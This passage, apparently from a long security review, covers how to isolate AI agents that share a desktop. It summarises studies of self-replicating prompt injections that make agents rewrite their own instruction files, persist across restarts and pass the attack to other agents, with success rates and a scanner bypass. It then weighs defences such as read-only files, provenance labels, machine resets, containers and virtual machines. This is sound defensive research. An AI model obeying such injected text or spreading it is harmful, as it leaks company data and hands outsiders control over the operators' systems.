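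Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024), which *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* (2026) reviews, showed an injection spreading from model to model when the models in a system communicate directly. In the 2026 studies, the systems also have lasting files and memories, so the injection can survive after the conversation ends.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on OpenClaw, a system in which Pirch and colleagues had also found weak separation of users and skills. OpenClaw loads its instruction files at every start without checking who wrote them. In the attack, a compromised agent meets a newcomer in a chat channel and persuades it to add text to its own AGENTS.md file. The compromised agent can share a link to a web page, recommend a malicious skill or post the text directly. Part of the text makes the newcomer run the attacker's task whenever it starts, and part makes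 it pass on the whole text when it next speaks in a shared channel.

The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models, none of them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A trial succeeded only if the text reached the file, the attacker's task ran after a restart, and the agent then passed the text on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Malicious skills worked in 82% of trials, posted text in 55% and web pages in 51%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, allowing up to three attempts raised the success rate from 54% to 78%.

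In further tests, Zhang and colleagues let the attack run for up to five hops. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops, while chains that used posted text averaged 3.0, because each agent paraphrased the text and made it vaguer. In 90 persistence trials, no agent removed the text from its own file during five restarts. The attack also worked on Hermes Agent, an independently built product, succeeding in 57% of trials after the researchers adapted it to get past a scanner for dangerous skills.

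Zha and Wang's attack needs less conversation because it writes to a file that the agent checks on a timer for work, so it continues without further messages from the attacker. They tested it on three open-source agent frameworks, which they keep anonymous while the developers work on fixes. The attack spread three hops within each framework, and three hops in a chain that crossed from one framework to another. They report that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied every time, but both are small models from earlier generations, and they have deferred detailed measurements to a later version of the paper.

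One test closely resembles the company's problem. An agent that could only handle files and messages passed the attacker's instructions to an agent that could run commands, and the second agent ran them. If agent A has no payroll access and agent B does, the attacker could use B in the same way.

*SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* simulates offices and households in which each person has an assistant with private memory, and the assistants never message one another. People ask their assistants to read and write reports, notes and code, then share the files with each other. A poisoned report leaves an instruction in one assistant's memory. When that assistant's user later asks for an unrelated document, the assistant sends the draft to the attacker's server, which inserts a fresh copy of the attack. The next person's assistant reads the document, and the cycle repeats.

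In the larger simulations, the attack reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight hops. An AI system and the researchers had optimised the attack for each model, so the figures reflect what a determined attacker could achieve, though they tested it on new goals and settings. Luna was also the most vulnerable of the three GPT-5.6 versions in Gray Swan's benchmark. The attack needs outbound access to the attacker's server, because otherwise each assistant has to reproduce the attack from memory and the text degrades with every hop.

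### From these tests to a shared desktop

| Work | What the agents or sessions shared | Models or products | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forever Security's tests, as Help Net Security reports them | One computer and, for Codex, one settings file | Codex and Claude Code | Later sessions; the tests did not follow spread between agents |
| Gadgil and colleagues | One workspace, used in successive sessions | Claude Code and Codex, two models each | Later sessions |
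| Zhang and colleagues | One physical computer and a message relay, but no files | OpenClaw with five models | Up to five hops |
| Zha and Wang | Messaging channels; each framework had an isolated workspace | Three anonymous frameworks | Three hops |
| *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* | Files that people passed on | OpenClaw with several models, including GPT-5.6 Luna | Up to eight hops |

None of these experiments put two agents with different jobs under one account and followed an injection from a web page through the first agent to the second. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents on one computer but kept the files separate, so the computer played no part in the spread. The Downloads-folder tests depend much more on what the machine shares, because one Codex session changes the settings that the next one loads. Hermes Agent has a similar weakness because it keeps one personality file for the whole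 machine. Zhang and colleagues point out that one successful write to that file would affect every session there.

The messaging studies still matter for desktops because the injections spread even though the agents kept separate files. A shared folder or memory gives an attacker another route and leaves the existing ones open. In *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS*, each file had to wait for a person to pass it on, a delay that a common downloads folder could remove.

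The success rates don't carry over so easily. OpenClaw agents in a group channel expect to talk to newcomers, whereas B has no reason to discuss its settings with A. Zhang and colleagues' compromised agents could also answer objections for up to eight turns in each attempt, which a note in a folder can't do. Even so, their first attempts succeeded only 22% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. The rate for a single file might be lower, unless B loads the file automatically.

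With three agents on one desktop, A can write directly to files that B and C both read, so the attacker doesn't need B to infect C. An injection that copies itself becomes important when the desktop is linked to other machines. If C also writes to a folder that another department's agents read, the injection could spread through C to agents that A can't contact.

### Read-only instruction files

Making instruction files read-only is meant to stop an agent from writing an attacker's text into them. Zhang and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw's built-in controls show why this protection has to cover every way of writing to the file. When they restricted the commands an agent could run, the attacker's task never ran, but the attacker's text still reached the AGENTS.md file in 75% of trials, compared with 79% without the restriction. Agents passed the text on in 70% of trials, compared with 76%.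 OpenClaw writes files through a separate tool, which the restriction didn't cover.

A sandbox reduced all of these rates to zero because the agent's changes went to a temporary container instead of the real file. But the researchers measured spread in a fresh session, so this result doesn't rule out an agent passing on an injection during its current session. Of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations they could analyse, none had the sandbox enabled.

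The company could use ordinary file permissions instead of a sandbox to make its files read-only, but an account other than the shared one would have to own them. Otherwise A, which runs under the shared account, could make them writable again. Protecting the existing files doesn't stop a browser from saving a new AGENTS.md in Downloads, so the harness should load instructions only from folders the company has chosen. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* recommends tying approval to the content of agent settings instead of the folder's path, because coding agents may keep trusting an approved folder after someone changes the settings in it.

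The drawback is that agents can no longer update their own standing instructions. If a supplier wants all invoices in a new format, C has to propose the change to a person, and the other agents keep using the old rule until that person approves it. Zhang and colleagues cite one OpenClaw operator who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and then went back to an older version. Commands are far more frequent than changes to instruction files, so approving only those changes should take less time.

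### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where text came from, so that software outside the model can restrict its use. Zha and Wang's defence labels a file as tainted if its content comes from outside or from an agent that has read outside content. The software then blocks the file from being loaded into a model that can still take high-risk actions. An agent that has directly read untrusted material, such as a web page, cannot take high-risk actions until a separate procedure clears the agent. Zha and Wang's proof that no injection can complete the cycle *W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *H*, in which a file is written, then read, and a high-risk action follows, assumes that the software tracks every relevant read and that no label gets lost.

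Those assumptions are hard to meet on a shared desktop. If A and B use different harnesses, both harnesses have to follow the same labels, and a command line or file tool that bypasses them breaks the guarantee. The labels also have to be hard to forge. Li and colleagues showed that three coding agents would accept a planted transcript record as a message from the user, so B has little reason to trust a label it merely reads in a file.

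The defence blocked every attack Zha and Wang tried on one of their frameworks, and they report that ordinary work continued. But their definition of a high-risk action includes sending messages and writing to shared files. Read strictly, this would stop A from saving its supplier comparison for the others after visiting a supplier's page, and C from answering a stranger's email after reading it. Someone would have to approve each result, or software would have to reduce it to fixed fields. Zha and Wang haven't yet published measurements of how much the checks slow agents down.

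### Separate memory and untrusted output

Giving each agent its own memory prevents A from writing directly into B's if the operating system enforces the separation. This has relatively little downside when the agents do unrelated jobs, as the company's three mostly do. It is less efficient for agents working on one project, because each has to learn the same facts again or receive them from another agent. Private memory alone doesn't stop an injection that arrives in a document, since every assistant in *SHARE-BORNE AI VIRUS* had private memory.

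Operators can also tell agents to treat one another's output as untrusted data. Zhang and colleagues tested such instructions on four models, using rules that OpenClaw's users had published. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding that web pages and other users' messages are data, not instructions, lowered it to 53%, a difference too small to mean much in 180 trials. Explicit rules against changing instruction files at an outsider's request lowered it to 37%. In many of the remaining failures, the rule and the attacker's text were in the same file, and the model followed whichever was more specific.

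A stricter version limits A's notes to the fixed fields that can keep planning apart from reading, so software would reject a note asking B to change someone's bank details. The company could accept this without much trouble, because B takes its orders from an employee and hardly needs A. In a team where one agent plans and the others carry out the plan, the operator has to let the planner give orders. The operator could then limit the damage by keeping the planner away from untrusted pages and restricting which orders each of the other agents will accept.

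## What is left behind when a desktop is reused

One agent can expose another even when they use a desktop at different times. Suppose the company stops running its agents together on a common desktop and has them take turns on one machine, with B working in payroll in the morning and A researching suppliers in the afternoon. If B's login is still in the browser, a malicious page that takes over A can reach the salary records hours after B has finished. This is exposure between successive users of a machine, in which something one user leaves behind gives an attacker a way into another's accounts, files or tasks.

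B is also at risk if A uses the desktop first, because a malicious page can get A to leave an instruction file or a changed setting that B loads later. Running B first puts its logins at risk instead, so neither order is safe. The company could give payroll a machine that A never uses, but that machine might sit idle for most of the month.

### Why operators keep machines warm

tianpan.co's *Browser Agent Session Bleed*, a practitioner's blog post, gives eight seconds as the time needed to start a fresh browser, which is too long for an agent that has to respond within two. Entire machines take longer. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, a new pool of cloud PCs can take up to 30 minutes to set up, according to Microsoft's *Use Cloud PC pool for computer use runs (preview)*. Operators therefore keep both ready in advance.

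Cleaning also takes time, which tempts operators to skimp on it. If a job takes two minutes and the reset after it takes three, each machine does useful work only 40% of the time, so the operator needs 25 machines to keep ten jobs running at once.

Closing the tab is quick but removes almost nothing, because logins are stored in the browser profile. The post on tianpan.co describes how one customer's login can carry over to another customer's job. An agent finishes the first job, the browser goes back to the pool, and the next agent opens the same site and is still logged in as the previous customer. The logs show a page that loaded and a click that worked, so nothing alerts the operator. This can happen without an attacker, though the post gives no figures on how often it does.

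Deleting the cookies is better but still incomplete. Playwright, an open-source library for controlling browsers from code, has a command for this, but according to Playwright's *BrowserContext* it removes only cookies. Tokens and private pages in the browser's other stores would remain. Playwright's *Isolation* warns that cleanup is easy to forget and that some traces, such as the record of visited links, cannot be removed. The alternative is to start from scratch for each job.

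### Three resets

The lightest way to start from scratch is to open a new browser context, a temporary profile with its own cookies and storage, much like an incognito window. It opens quickly because the browser is already running. Ordinary contexts write no browsing data to disk, and Playwright normally deletes their downloads when they close. Contexts help only if the harness closes the old one and opens a new one for every job. Playwright's testing software does this automatically, but developers of an agent pool have to set it up themselves.

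Some browser settings undo this benefit by keeping data after a session ends. Playwright's *BrowserType* describes a persistent context, which keeps cookies and storage in a folder on the disk. It also describes an optional folder for recordings and network logs, which remains after the browser closes. Network logs can contain session tokens. Playwright's tool for AI agents uses a persistent profile by default, so logins survive from one session to the next, according to Playwright's *Browser Profiles and Emulation*. An isolated mode discards them, but the operator can then load saved logins from a file at the start of each session. Loading them would let B start work sooner, but A might be able to read the file.

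Deleting the whole browser profile removes its stored logins but leaves downloads and agent settings elsewhere on the disk. An operator can go further and delete the account's entire folder, as Microsoft used to do on Windows 365 Flex shared machines, which are cloud PCs that people use in turn. According to PUPUWEB's *MC1381108* (2026), a repost of a Microsoft notice to administrators, signing out removed the user's folder but left installed programs and other changes to the system. A user with permission to install software could therefore leave a program for the next user.

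Restoring the machine from a clean image removes those changes as well. Microsoft began previewing this for Flex in April, as Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 365 Enterprise and Windows 365 Flex* records, and planned to make it the default in July unless administrators opted out. The notice that PUPUWEB reposted puts the reset at a few minutes. It also shows two limits:

- Microsoft refreshes the snapshot every 24 hours, so a reset removes an attacker's changes only if the latest snapshot doesn't contain them.
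- An optional feature carries a user's Desktop, Documents and some application settings from one session to the next. If the company's three agents all signed in as the same user, an instruction file that A left in Documents could follow B onto a clean machine.

The table compares what can remain after each reset, assuming the operator has not turned on any feature that saves data for later sessions.

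| What an earlier agent left | New browser context | Browser profile deleted | Account's folder deleted | Machine restored from a clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies and site storage | Absent from the new context | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Files and agent settings in the account's folder | Remain | Mostly remain | Gone | Gone |
| Programs installed for the whole machine | Remain | Remain | Remain | Gone |
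| Files on a shared drive | Remain | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Tokens already sent to an attacker | Still work | Still work | Still work | Still work |

### How Windows 365 for Agents resets its machines

Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026) announced pools of cloud PCs that agents check out for a task and check in afterward. Microsoft's *Agent session lifecycle* describes the process:

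1. An administrator creates a pool, choosing the image, region and size, and which agents may use it.
2. An agent asks for a machine, and the service reserves one for that session.
3. The agent connects through an authenticated channel and works. No other agent gets the machine in the meantime.
4. When the agent finishes, or sends no request for 30 minutes, the service closes the channel, resets the machine and returns it to the pool. If the machine has failed a health check, the service quarantines and replaces it.

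Each agent has its own account in Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service, separate from any employee's. Microsoft describes this identity as "bound to the session, not the device". The agent signs in again for each session, but the tokens it receives are bound to the machine it has borrowed, and Microsoft's *Agent authentication model* says that nobody can replay them from another device. At check-in, according to Microsoft's *Security overview*, the service destroys all credentials and tokens and returns the machine to its original state.

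If this works as described, A would find none of B's logins on the machine, and B would find none of A's files. Microsoft's records would also show which agent had acted.

Some gaps would remain. Microsoft's promise about replay covers only its own session tokens. A payroll site may accept an Entra login and then issue an ordinary cookie, which A could copy and send out before the reset. Sessions have no maximum length, and Microsoft suggests that an agent waiting for outside work send a trivial request at least every half hour. A compromised agent could do the same to postpone the reset, unless the company sets its own time limit.

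The company also should not expect a health check to detect an injection, because a machine may still work perfectly after an agent has uploaded the salary records to a stranger's website.

The reset also means that work must be stored elsewhere. Microsoft advises developers to save an agent's progress outside the machine, so that an agent that loses its session can resume from the last checkpoint on a new machine. If the checkpoint contains an injected instruction, the agent will load the instruction again on the clean machine.

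Copilot Studio's pools run on the same service but don't give each agent a separate identity. Computer use there runs under the Entra user account that owns the connection, and the Windows login also signs the agent in to other services. If one employee's account owned the connections for A, B and C, all three would act as that employee, even on separate, freshly reset machines. Companies can also supply their own machine for Copilot Studio. Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* explains that jobs on such a machine are queued and run one after another. Microsoft doesn't describe a reset between jobs, so the company would probably have to arrange its own.

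All of this describes the documented design, and no independent test of the reset in Windows 365 for Agents appears to have been published. A customer could run one with a pool of one machine by leaving a marked cookie, a file, a changed agent setting and an installed program, checking the machine in, and looking for them in the next session. By the rule of thumb used above for browser attacks, even 300 clean resets in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of about 1%.

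### Copying a desktop that is already signed in

A freshly reset machine lacks the logins an agent may need. *TClone* describes a system that instead copies a live desktop with its programs still running. An agent can then try several plans from the same starting point, each in its own copy, or branch, and keep the branch where the plan worked and discard the others.

The system briefly freezes the desktop, records its running programs and rebuilds them in a new container, the branch. It saves time by not copying most of the memory at first. The original and the branch share each memory page until one of them changes it, and the one making the change then gets a private copy. Files work in a similar way. Each branch has its own screen, cursor and clipboard.

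In the researchers' tests on an ordinary desktop computer, making 16 branches took about 10 seconds, and the branches used about 9 gigabytes of memory. CRIU, an established Linux tool for saving and restoring running programs, took more than 50 seconds and used about 14 gigabytes. Complete tasks ran up to 1.9 times as fast as with virtual machines and 1.5 times as fast as with CRIU.

The copy includes the browser's cookies and the memory of the running browser, so if the employee has signed in to payroll, each branch can start out signed in too. TClone closes connections to outside servers when it makes a branch, because a server can't safely treat two copies as one computer. Each branch has to reconnect, but this doesn't log it out of payroll, because an ordinary cookie also works over a new connection.

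Running many branches gives an attacker more chances. If each of 16 branches had an independent 1% chance of obeying instructions on a malicious page, the chance that at least one would obey would be 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Real branches often open the same pages, so the true figure would probably be lower. But one compromised branch is enough to steal the employee's data, and discarding the branch afterward doesn't undo the theft.

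TClone can't undo an email or a payment either. Its designers suggest restricting a branch's network access, delaying its outside actions or asking a person to approve them. Delay would suit an email that can wait until the agent has chosen a branch, but would work less well on a website where the agent has to submit one form before it can see the next.

The designers also want to keep branches from inheriting all of the user's authority. They record which files and system functions each application uses when a person operates it, and allow the branch only those. An agent browsing the web would have no access to the keys that log in to other computers. But the browser needs its own cookies, so the branch would stay signed in to payroll. The recordings also miss tools that agents use and people don't, such as automation scripts. Jobs like installing software need a separate policy. The researchers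 measured only performance, so nobody knows how well these restrictions would contain an injected agent.

Data from a branch can remain after the branch is gone. TClone saves memory to disk so that an agent can return to an earlier state, and those saved copies may contain working tokens. When an agent merges a successful branch into the user's desktop, any file an attacker planted in the branch may be copied too, unless a policy or a person blocks it. A cautious operator could copy the desktop before anyone signs in, then sign in only on the branches that need an account.

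### Recovering from a suspected compromise

Suppose the company discovers on Tuesday that A obeyed a malicious page on Monday. The pool has since reset A's machine, but the reset doesn't revoke a payroll cookie that A had already sent to the attacker. Moving a web session to another computer is easy because Playwright can export cookies and site storage to one file and load them into another browser.

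The company therefore also has to end the web sessions at the websites. Logging out in one browser may leave a site's other sessions active, so the employee should use the option to sign out everywhere, or ask the site's administrator to revoke every session. Changing the password ends existing sessions only on some sites. The company has to revoke keys for online services separately, because they don't depend on a web session.

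The order matters. If the company revokes the sessions while A is still running, A may be able to sign in again with a saved password. A sensible sequence would be:

1. Stop the agent and disconnect its machine from the network, but keep the disk if investigators need it.
2. From a different, clean machine, end the web sessions, revoke the keys and change the passwords.
3. Look for changes in the accounts themselves, such as a new forwarding rule in the mailbox or altered bank details in payroll.
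4. Check the shared folders, checkpoints and memory that agents will load again.
5. Restore the machine from an image made before the compromise, and only then sign in.

The image may need replacing if it contains a login or an attacker's change. Microsoft warns that editing a pool's settings in Windows 365 for Agents doesn't automatically rebuild the existing machines, so an administrator may have to rebuild them separately.

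An automatic reset can destroy evidence before anyone knows there was an attack. Microsoft keeps audit records outside the machine. These can link an employee's request to the agent's logins and later actions, but they may not show which words on a page misled the agent. The harness's record of screenshots and model output could show them, provided the company stores it where other agents can't read it.

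Separate identities make recovery less disruptive. If each agent has its own Entra account, an administrator can disable A's and leave the others working. On the shared desktop, the company has to end every session, and B and C stop until the employee signs in again. Even with separate identities, someone has to end A's sessions at any website that issued its own cookie.

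## Isolation by profile, account, container and virtual machine

Resetting a machine between jobs protects agents that take turns on it, but agents that work at the same time need an isolation boundary, a mechanism outside the model that stops one agent's processes from reaching another's data, screen or input. The usual choices, from weakest to strongest, are a separate browser context or profile, a separate operating-system account, a container, a lightweight virtual machine and a full virtual machine. This ranking roughly reflects how much software an attacker has to break to cross the boundary.

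A compromised agent mostly uses access it already has. If the operator lets agents A and B open the same folder, putting them in separate virtual machines doesn't stop A from reading what B saves there.

### Browser contexts and profiles

The browser enforces the separation between contexts by attaching to each request only the cookies of the context that made it. If A and B have separate contexts, A gets a login page when it opens the payroll site. Separate profiles work much the same way.

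The agents still share the browser's main process, the operating-system account, the clipboard and the screen. Code on a malicious page would need a flaw in the browser to cross from A's context into B's. But if A controls the whole desktop, it can click in B's open window or start the browser with B's profile without exploiting a flaw.

A browser context is a much better boundary when the harness gives agent A access only to its own pages. The harness passes along clicks and screenshots for that context and offers no command line, file tool or view of the whole screen. An attacker who took over A would then need a flaw in the harness or the browser to reach the other agents. This setup might suit the company because all three of its agents work on websites, and it costs very little. But a single flaw in the browser's main process could expose all three agents' logins, so the company might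 want to run payroll elsewhere.

### Accounts with their own desktops

When each agent has its own operating-system account, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks that account's permissions each time the agent tries to open a file. If each account also has its own desktop session, the agents no longer share a screen, clipboard or input. They still share the kernel, system services and installed programs. To get from one agent to another, an attacker would need a flaw in the kernel or a privileged service, or a mistake in the permissions.

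AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out desktops and lets customers put several users on one machine. By default, these users can see one another's usernames, running processes and data saved in common locations, according to AWS's *Key considerations for single versus multi-session fleets on Amazon WorkSpaces Applications*. Anyone with administrator rights can also read private information from other users' sessions. AWS considers this isolation typically sufficient for users within one organisation or another trusted environment. An injected agent doesn't fit that description very well, because a stranger is deciding what it does with the company's account.

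An agent may be more likely to reach another agent's session through a permissions mistake than through a kernel flaw. Administrators can have scripts run when a session starts or ends, and AWS's *Use Session Scripts on Multi-Session Fleets* warns that users must not be able to edit them. The scripts may run as another user or as SYSTEM, the most powerful account on Windows, so an agent that could edit one might get another agent's access when the script next runs.

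Applications can also mix up their users' data. AWS tells customers to check that a program has no fixed file paths that assume a single user, and that its file dialogs open the current user's folders. Old business software probably fails these checks more often than modern software. It also often lacks a programming interface, which gives companies a particular reason to run it through computer-use agents.

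### The Windows agent workspace

Microsoft has built accounts and sessions of this kind for agents. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (October 2025) presented the design together with Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks and types in a person's own programs. Windows gives the agent a standard account without administrator rights and runs the agent's programs under it. The agent works in an agent workspace, which has its own desktop and a limited view of the user's desktop. Microsoft says that the workspace relies on recognised security boundaries and that it will fix flaws in them under its usual rules. Neither OpenAI nor Cua makes a comparable promise about separate cursors.

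Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (last updated December 2025) describes the preview's workspace as a separate Windows session. Each agent has its own workspace and permissions, and access granted to one agent doesn't automatically extend to the others. The feature is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and doing so turns it on for everyone who uses the machine.

An agent account can use any program installed for all users and any folder that every signed-in account can open, such as the public profiles. Its access to the user's own profile directory is limited, but it can ask to read and write six folders there (Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos). In the earliest builds, users could withhold these folders only by turning the whole feature off. Later builds ask for consent by default and offer three settings for each agent, which apply to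 all six folders together: always allow, ask every time and never allow.

Browsers on Windows normally keep their profiles in the user's directory but outside those six folders. An agent in the workspace should therefore be unable to read the employee's cookies, and the browser it opens under its own account should start without her logins. She would have to sign in to payroll inside B's workspace and to the mailbox inside C's. This is less convenient than one shared browser, but it stops A from using the payroll session.

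In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, a toolkit that lets developers of any agent request this kind of isolation. A developer specifies what the agent may reach, and Windows enforces the limits while the agent runs. The toolkit was to start with two forms of isolation:

- Process isolation keeps an agent's code inside the user's own session but restricts which files and network domains it can reach. It starts quickly and suits coding agents. GitHub's command-line coding agent already uses it.
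- Session isolation gives the agent a separate account, desktop, clipboard and input devices. Microsoft says this mitigates fake windows, injected clicks and keystrokes, and leaks of data between sessions.

Windows also records each isolated agent's activity under that agent's own identity. If a salary file changed, the company could find out whether A, B or the employee had changed it.

The company's three agents need session isolation, but the first release of this feature supports only non-interactive sessions. An agent that looks at windows and clicks on them ordinarily needs an interactive session, so the first release probably suits background automation better. Lightweight virtual machines and Linux containers are also on Microsoft's roadmap. Microsoft's announcement describes what the toolkit should do and reports no test against a compromised agent.

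### Two accounts and one Documents folder

Suppose A and B each have their own account and workspace, and the employee has chosen "always allow" for both. A saves its supplier comparisons in the employee's Documents folder. B saves a monthly salary report there and imports new bank details from a spreadsheet in the same folder. A malicious page then takes over A.

A can't see B's desktop, type into it or use B's payroll login. But it can open the salary report and upload it to a website. It can also change an account number in the spreadsheet before B imports it, or leave a file of instructions where B will find it. The attacker doesn't have to bypass Windows' access controls, because A's account already has permission to use the folder.

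Changing the setting to "ask every time" would help little. Windows would ask the employee whether the agent may use the folders, without showing what A is about to write. She has a good reason to agree, since A has to save its comparison somewhere.

The company could instead choose "never allow" for both agents and set up separate folders. Microsoft lets users share a folder with an agent's account in the same way as with a colleague's, so ordinary file permissions are enough:

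| Folder | Agent A | Agent B | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier comparisons | Read and write | No access | Read and write |
| New bank details | No access | Read | Read and write |
| Salary reports | No access | Read and write | Read and write |

With these permissions, A can neither read nor change anything that B uses. If B later needed the supplier comparisons, the company could give it read-only access. That would protect A's files from B, but A could again pass instructions to B unless software first reduced the comparisons to fixed fields.

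Removing the common folder can reduce the risk more than replacing accounts with virtual machines, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a compromised A has a 10% chance of exposing B through the folder and, independently, a 1% chance of breaking out of its account. The chance that A exposes B, *q* in the earlier calculation, is then 1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.01), or 10.9%. Replacing the accounts with virtual machines that A has only a 0.01% chance of breaking out of would lower *q* to 10.0%, while keeping the accounts and removing the folder would lower it to 1%.

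### Containers and the Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

A container is a group of processes with its own view of the machine's files, network and other processes. The kernel enforces the separation between containers, as it does between accounts, and all the containers on a machine normally share one kernel. To get from one container to another, an attacker would have to find a flaw in that kernel or a mistake in the set-up. Common mistakes are sharing one of the machine's folders with several containers and giving a container access to the program that manages the others.

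A container does not always isolate an agent better than a separate account does. Its main advantage is that it starts with only what the operator puts into it, whereas a new account on an existing machine has access to the programs and public folders already there. Operators can easily lose this advantage by adding conveniences. For instance, the CuaBot containers automatically exchanged their clipboards with the host.

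Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, has a project called Agent Sandbox for this purpose. The project's guide to computer use describes giving each agent its own desktop or browser. One template runs a browser for a Gemini model. Another provides a full desktop, with a code editor and command line, that people can watch and operate through a web page.

The guide says each environment is completely separated from the operator's systems, but it doesn't specify what enforces this at the kernel level. Kubernetes containers on one machine ordinarily share a kernel, unless the operator chooses a runtime that gives each group of containers its own. The company would have to check whether the kernel is shared before treating the sandbox as stronger than an ordinary container.

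The guide recommends combining the sandbox with network policies, which restrict what each container may contact. Kubernetes lets containers contact one another by default, so without such a policy A could try to open the web page that controls B's desktop. If that page had no password, A would get B's screen and command line without needing to exploit a flaw in the kernel.

### Lightweight and full virtual machines

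Each virtual machine runs its own kernel. A program called the hypervisor divides the physical computer among the virtual machines, using features built into the processor. If A exploits a flaw in its own kernel, it gains control of only its own virtual machine. To reach B, it would also have to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in the virtual devices that connect each machine to the outside.

A full virtual machine imitates a whole computer. A lightweight one, often called a micro-VM, leaves out most of the virtual devices and starts from a smaller image. This makes it faster to start and can make it harder to attack, because each virtual device adds code that might contain a flaw. The quality of the hypervisor probably matters more than the size of the machine, although full virtual machines are usually ranked highest for isolation.

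Microsoft proposes micro-VMs for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code, citing research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. It expects a computer to fit more micro-VMs than full virtual machines, but gives no figures. An attacker who takes over a capable agent might not need to know how to exploit a kernel if the agent can work it out. The 1% in the calculation above may therefore rise as models improve, which strengthens the case for a separate kernel even if today's attacks rarely need a kernel exploit.

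AWS's *Isolation on Physical Hosts* describes how AWS uses virtual machines to isolate its rented desktops from one another. The hypervisor keeps each machine's processor time and memory separate, and gives it a virtual disk instead of access to the physical one. It also sets memory to zero before another machine receives it. The machines still share a physical processor, and processor flaws have occasionally let one machine infer another's data. Such attacks take a lot of work, though, and a shared folder would be a much easier target.

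### Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents

AWS opened its hosted desktops to agents in a preview on May 5, 2026 (*Amazon WorkSpaces now lets AI agents operate desktop applications (Preview)*, 2026). The agent runs wherever the customer chooses and connects to a Windows desktop in Amazon's cloud, where it can click, type and take screenshots.

AWS calls a group of such desktops a fleet. A single-session fleet gives each user a separate virtual machine, while a multi-session fleet puts several users on one machine under different accounts. AWS's preview documentation, *Learn more about agents accessing WorkSpaces*, listed multi-session fleets as unsupported and gave no reason. Agents could therefore use only single-session fleets, which provide stronger isolation.

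It is unclear whether this is still the case. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (June 30, 2026) announces support for fleets connected to a company's central directory of accounts, which the preview had also excluded, but doesn't mention multi-session fleets. The prerequisites in AWS's *Get started providing agents with access to WorkSpaces Applications* don't mention them either.

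According to AWS's *WorkSpaces Applications MCP server*, the manual for the service that connects agents to desktops, only one agent can use a session at a time, so agents that run at the same time need separate sessions. Two agents might still share a machine, because a multi-session machine runs several sessions at once. A customer could find out by trying to connect an agent to a multi-session fleet.

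It is also uncertain why AWS originally excluded agents. In its comparison of the two kinds of fleet, AWS says that separate machines prevent a privileged user from seeing what others are doing, which would be a good reason to keep agents apart. But the comparison is about users in general, and AWS doesn't connect it to the rule for agents. The reason might just as well have been that the preview lacked the software for several sessions.

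A feature AWS added in June could create a security risk if agents ever shared a machine. Customers can install extra tools on the desktop, such as one for reading files, and the service offers them to the agent. The service finds these tools through a configuration file in a machine-wide folder and starts each one under the session user's account. If A could edit that file on a shared machine, it might get B's session to start a program of the attacker's choice.

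The manual also states that a named user can have only one active session per fleet. If the company ran its three agents in one fleet at the same time, it would have to give them three different user names. This limit helps by encouraging separate identities, but the employee could still sign in with the same payroll password in all three desktops' browsers.

### NVIDIA's red-team guidance

NVIDIA's red team has ranked the controls it wants around coding agents. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats three as mandatory:

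- The agent can't open network connections except to known and approved places.
- The agent can't write files outside its workspace, meaning the folder assigned to its task.
- The agent can't write to any agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace, and the user can't approve an exception.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits. An application can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control what the resulting program does. Attackers exploit this by using a permitted tool to run a forbidden one, much as Gemini CLI's model got around its file tool in Li and colleagues' experiment.

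NVIDIA lists a separate kernel as a recommended control, not a mandatory one. Its other recommendations include running the agent as its own user, keeping secrets out of its environment and preventing it from reading files outside its workspace. Ranking a separate kernel below the mandatory controls makes sense if injected agents mostly do damage with ordinary access, and NVIDIA says it drew on the red team's experience. On a shared desktop, though, the limit on reading should probably be mandatory, because the other agents' files and logins are outside A's workspace.

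The network rule would protect some of the company's agents better than others. B needs to contact the payroll site and perhaps a sign-in service, so a list of two or three addresses would do. A compromised B could then no longer send salary records to an unknown server, although it could still change someone's bank details within payroll. C needs only the mail server, but it could still send data out by email. A researches suppliers whose addresses nobody knows in advance, so it needs most of the web. The rule is therefore weakest for A, the agent most exposed to malicious pages, and the company has to rely on keeping valuable data out of A's reach.

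NVIDIA also rejects letting an agent reuse a user's approval, at least for actions that would otherwise break the isolation. By that standard, the "always allow" options for applications in Codex and folders in Windows are too permissive. NVIDIA suggests letting the agent work freely inside its own workspace, so that approval requests stay rare enough for people to keep reading them.

### Which parts of a desktop agents can safely share

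Stronger boundaries use more computing resources, mainly because each agent gets its own copy of programs that are already running for the others. *CUA-Sandbox* (Yan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to avoid this duplication when training and testing agents in many parallel environments. The system is not a Cua product. The usual method gives each environment a complete copy in Docker, the best-known container software. CUA-Sandbox shares some running programs between environments and gives each environment a private "capsule" for everything the agent might change.

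The system labels each agent's actions with the identity of its capsule. For each resource *k*, such as a database, the version in environment *i* is *b*ₖ ⊕ δᵢ,ₖ, meaning the shared original *b*ₖ with the environment's own changes δᵢ,ₖ laid over it. The agent's writes go only into those private changes. The system counts as isolated only if *W*ᵢ ∩ *W*ⱼ = ∅ for any two different environments *i* and *j*, where *W*ᵢ and *W*ⱼ are the sets of places each can write to.

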